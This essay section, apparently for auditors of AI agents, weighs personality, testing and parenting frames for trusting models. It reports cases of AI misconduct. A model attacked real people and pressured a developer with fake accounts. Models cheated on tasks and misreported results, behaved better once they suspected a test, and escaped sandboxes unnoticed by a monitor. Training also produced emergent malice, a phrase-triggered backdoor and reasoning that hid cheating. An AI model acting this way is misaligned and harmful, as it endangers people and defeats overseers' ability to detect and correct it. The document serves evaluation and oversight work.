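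The study applies a stricter standard than an auditor needs, because it tests whether models resemble people. A model whose agreeable self-ratings always went with less sycophancy would fail, even though a reviewer could use those ratings to predict its conduct. Some links between self-ratings and conduct are probably real, since chance alone would make only about 5% of the links tested significant at the usual threshold, but no one could guess their direction from knowing people.

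The models tested are also old by now, and the largest ones did better. Qwen3 235B matched the human pattern 82% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, although only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. Newer models may match it more often.

An incident from July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they have closed all of it. During a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving harmful code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and also asked the model about the test's scope. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,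 it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

An ethics quiz would have shown a firm that Mythos 5 could identify the harm, but not whether it would avoid causing it. Giving a model a questionnaire amounts to interviewing it and scoring the answers, and auditors don't accept an interview alone as proof that a control works.

A reputation for honesty can also lead reviewers to dismiss good evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a built-in temptation to cheat. The model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first assumed the automatic grader's remaining alarms were bugs, when in fact the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Peralice describes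 the results as tentative. But if someone looking for cheating can dismiss a correct alarm because the model seems honest, a busy accounts manager can too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Models may have character-like patterns even if their self-ratings are poor. Some of the best evidence for the personality frame comes from training that went wrong in an unexpectedly broad way.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a chosen set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, including proposals that AI enslave humanity and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions. The researchers called the effect emergent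 misalignment.

They also tried a version in which the users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The code was just as flawed, but training on it did not make the model malicious elsewhere.

The personality frame explains both results rather well. In the text a model learns from, people who secretly hand over dangerous code tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, while people who write it for a class tend to be teachers. Training a model to imitate one part of a character seems to make the rest of that character more likely. The tool frame doesn't explain the results, because people don't expect a defect in a tool to cause unrelated kinds of bad behavior.

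Runjin Chen and colleagues found an internal counterpart, which they described in *Persona Vectors* (2025). While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as malice, and again under instructions to avoid it. They averaged the internal numbers for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

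persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

The result is a direction in the model's internal numbers, and pushing the numbers that way made the model's answers more malicious. The researchers also measured how far additional training had moved a model in that direction, and the distance correlated closely with how strongly its answers showed the trait afterwards. The method also worked for sycophancy and making things up. Even training on wrong solutions to mathematics problems could make a model's answers more malicious.

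A trait can predict conduct in a new setting if researchers measure it inside the model or in what the model does, instead of asking the model about itself. Most firms can't measure traits inside the model, because they rent it from a vendor who doesn't let them see its internal numbers. Chen and colleagues worked with two fairly small models and crude traits, and nobody has published a persona vector for a trait as specific as care with supplier discounts.

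A firm can still act on the finding about broad effects. Suppose it trains its invoice agent on five years of clerks' decisions, including some approvals of invoices the clerks should have questioned. Nobody has tested what such examples would do to an agent, but they might affect more than its approvals. The firm should also test whether the agent still reports missing documents, keeps salaries confidential and writes accurate messages to suppliers. A bank validator who checks only the number a model was built to estimate would not run these tests.

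Testing more widely won't always be enough. Betley and colleagues also made a model that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The model was malicious on other subjects only when the phrase was there, so no number of tests without it would have revealed the behavior.

### When the model suspects a test

Newer models often reason about whether a situation is real, which makes it harder to certify a model's character by watching it in difficult situations, even if conduct is better evidence than self-description. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its written reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

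Buying from a different country won't avoid the problem for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models.

The 96% is easy to misread because a model can consider that it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and do what it would have done anyway. Claude's Constitution asks for the latter, "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". An auditor needs to know how closely the model meets this standard, since every other test of its character depends on it.

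cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has published little about this. In the company's own audits, an automated investigator examines what is going on inside the model, and a judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the score doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been, or by how much.

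Two experiments tested the effect directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one of the tempting tasks, peralice added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without. The result also bears on Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

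*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, all from long tasks where an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose.

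The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added said that behavior was being tested, which nearly reveals the test's purpose. On this reading, whether an agent suspects a test matters less than what it guesses the tester wants, and a good agent that guesses wrong can look bad.

An audit could greatly understate how often an agent cheats, which should worry an auditor more than overstating it. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of ordinary tasks but only 7% of those it takes for tests, and it recognizes 96% of the auditor's cases as tests. The auditor will measure a rate of about 8% (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34), less than a quarter of the true rate. These figures come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The real gap may therefore be much smaller, but the auditor can't determine its size from the 8% alone.

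The same doubt applies to claims of improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Either would produce good scores, so more good scores of the same kind won't show which was responsible.

Bad conduct in a test is harder to explain away. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. They recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. The recommendation also makes sense for an accounts department, because an agent that is careless whenever it thinks it is in an exercise will be careless with real money if it mistakes a real payment for an exercise.

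Auditors face a similar problem with people, who tend to behave better during an audit. They respond by examining records from the rest of the year. A firm can do the same with an agent by rechecking a random sample of its ordinary work. It can also add flawed invoices to the live queue, with realistic supplier histories and payment blocked, and compare the agent's error rate on them with its rate in the vendor's tests. If the two rates differ a lot, the certificate is poor evidence of how the agent performs in ordinary work, however many cases it covers.

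A certificate also covers only what someone thought to test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not exist yet.

### Raising an AI

In the parenting frame, people come to trust a model by shaping its values instead of inspecting them afterwards. The best-known academic case for this approach is Croeser and Eckersley's *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper draws on radical and queer theories of parenting, which aim to nurture someone whose experiences, goals and understanding of the world will be very different from the parents' own, whereas parents often hope their children will turn out like them. Croeser and Eckersley expect any future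 AI that thinks and acts as broadly as a person to differ from people in these ways. They propose a spectrum of principles, some for current machine learning and others for when such an AI seems closer.

This is a proposal rather than a finding, and it concerns AI in general more than AI at work. It does contain a useful warning that an agent given a firm's payment policy may not understand it as a clerk would. The idea of nurturing difference is less useful in this case, because the firm wants the agent to calculate discounts the firm's way.

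*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a scheme by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank, that compares today's specialized AI to a small child, general AI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult, with less parental control at each stage. The paper rejects permissive parenting because a "child machine" could do great damage if it gained control of safety-critical systems. It recommends parenting that supports autonomy through love, reason and respect, starting with maximum care and control, as for a newborn.

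Starting with tight control is sound advice for any agent. Parents then give teenagers more freedom, partly because teenagers have better judgment than small children and partly because they have a right to run their own lives. But Glenn's scheme ties freedom to capability, and greater capability doesn't by itself make a system safer. It may also make the system harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

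AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments) while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Because of that 16%, a compliance officer should keep the limits where they are or tighten them, even though a parent might take the refusals as a sign of maturity.

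The 2026 paper also suggests talking respectfully with current systems so that they can learn ethical conduct from the conversation. This mostly doesn't work for a deployed agent because, as with a correction to a single memo, the agent may not retain the lesson unless someone changes its instructions or the model.

Developers mix their comparisons when they describe how they shape their models' values. Anthropic's January 2026 version of Claude's Constitution explains the reasons for its advice, and the company wrote that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, which is close to the parenting frame. But the document also tells Claude to treat instructions from a business customer somewhat like those of an employer. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, or users, and reads more like a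 staff handbook.

Neither document is itself evidence of what the model does. To make a model behave as such a document describes, a developer trains it on example answers and then has it produce many answers to the same request. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores them. The training software then adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. A good parent can see that a child has drawn the wrong lesson and explain again. The training software uses only the scores, so it will strengthen an unintended habit as much as an intended one if both earn the same score.

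### A penalty on the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a case in which this happened by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. A model cheats when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also acted on the written reasoning.

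Cheng quotes the relevant passage of the report, which gives three measurements.

| Measurement | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about cheating in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for such wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by 61%, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. If the solutions contained 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. So someone who read the reasoning closely could still have found most of the cheating at the end.

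In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, the amount of such wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But Google compared only two runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any production model. The size of the effect could be quite different in a large run.

The obvious comparison is with a child punished for owning up. A child who is shouted at for admitting to breaking a vase will probably admit to less in future, but may not break fewer things. *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, 2011) provides some evidence for this. It studied three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An adult told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Children from the punitive school were more likely to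 lie about peeking and better at keeping up the lie. The researchers could not assign children to schools at random, so the families may have differed too.

The comparison explains the most important point about Google's result, which is that a penalty discourages whatever the person giving it can see. It also explains why a fall in confessions is poor evidence of better conduct. Employers know this from safety reporting, where punishing staff for near misses mostly stops them from reporting near misses.

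The comparison gets the mechanism wrong, however. A child who hides a broken vase knows what happened, expects trouble and decides to keep quiet. Google's result doesn't require any of this. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut scored worse than reasoning that led to the same shortcut without mentioning it, so training made the second kind more common. The model may have had no more intention to hide than a moth species that evolves to be harder for birds to see. The result is still serious for someone who relies on the reasoning, but reassurance, forgiveness or an appeal to conscience is unlikely to fix it.

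A model's written reasoning differs from a child's confession because the model writes it while working toward an answer, like the working in a mathematics exam. Penalizing the reasoning can so change how the model reaches its answer as well as what it reveals. In Google's run, the model took shortcuts more often and revealed them less, though cheating can also increase during training for other reasons.

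Developers also have options that parents lack. They can stop the grader from seeing the model's reasoning, whereas a mother can't avoid hearing a confession. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can also discard the damaged model and go back to a copy from before the mistake, where a parent would have to spend years winning back a child's trust. If the developer notices the mistake, this remedy is much better than anything the parenting frame suggests. An auditor could therefore ask for a list of everything that affects the score in training, and for a check on each run that the written reasoning isn't on the list.

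An accounts department can make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose managers complain whenever the invoice agent reports doubt about a discount in its memo, because each report takes up ten minutes of their time, and an administrator keeps rewording the agent's instructions until the complaints stop. The agent will report less doubt whether or not its matching has improved. The department should judge the agent by how often its amounts agree with an independent recalculation, and count its reports of doubt separately. If those reports fall but the errors don't, someone should restore the old instructions.
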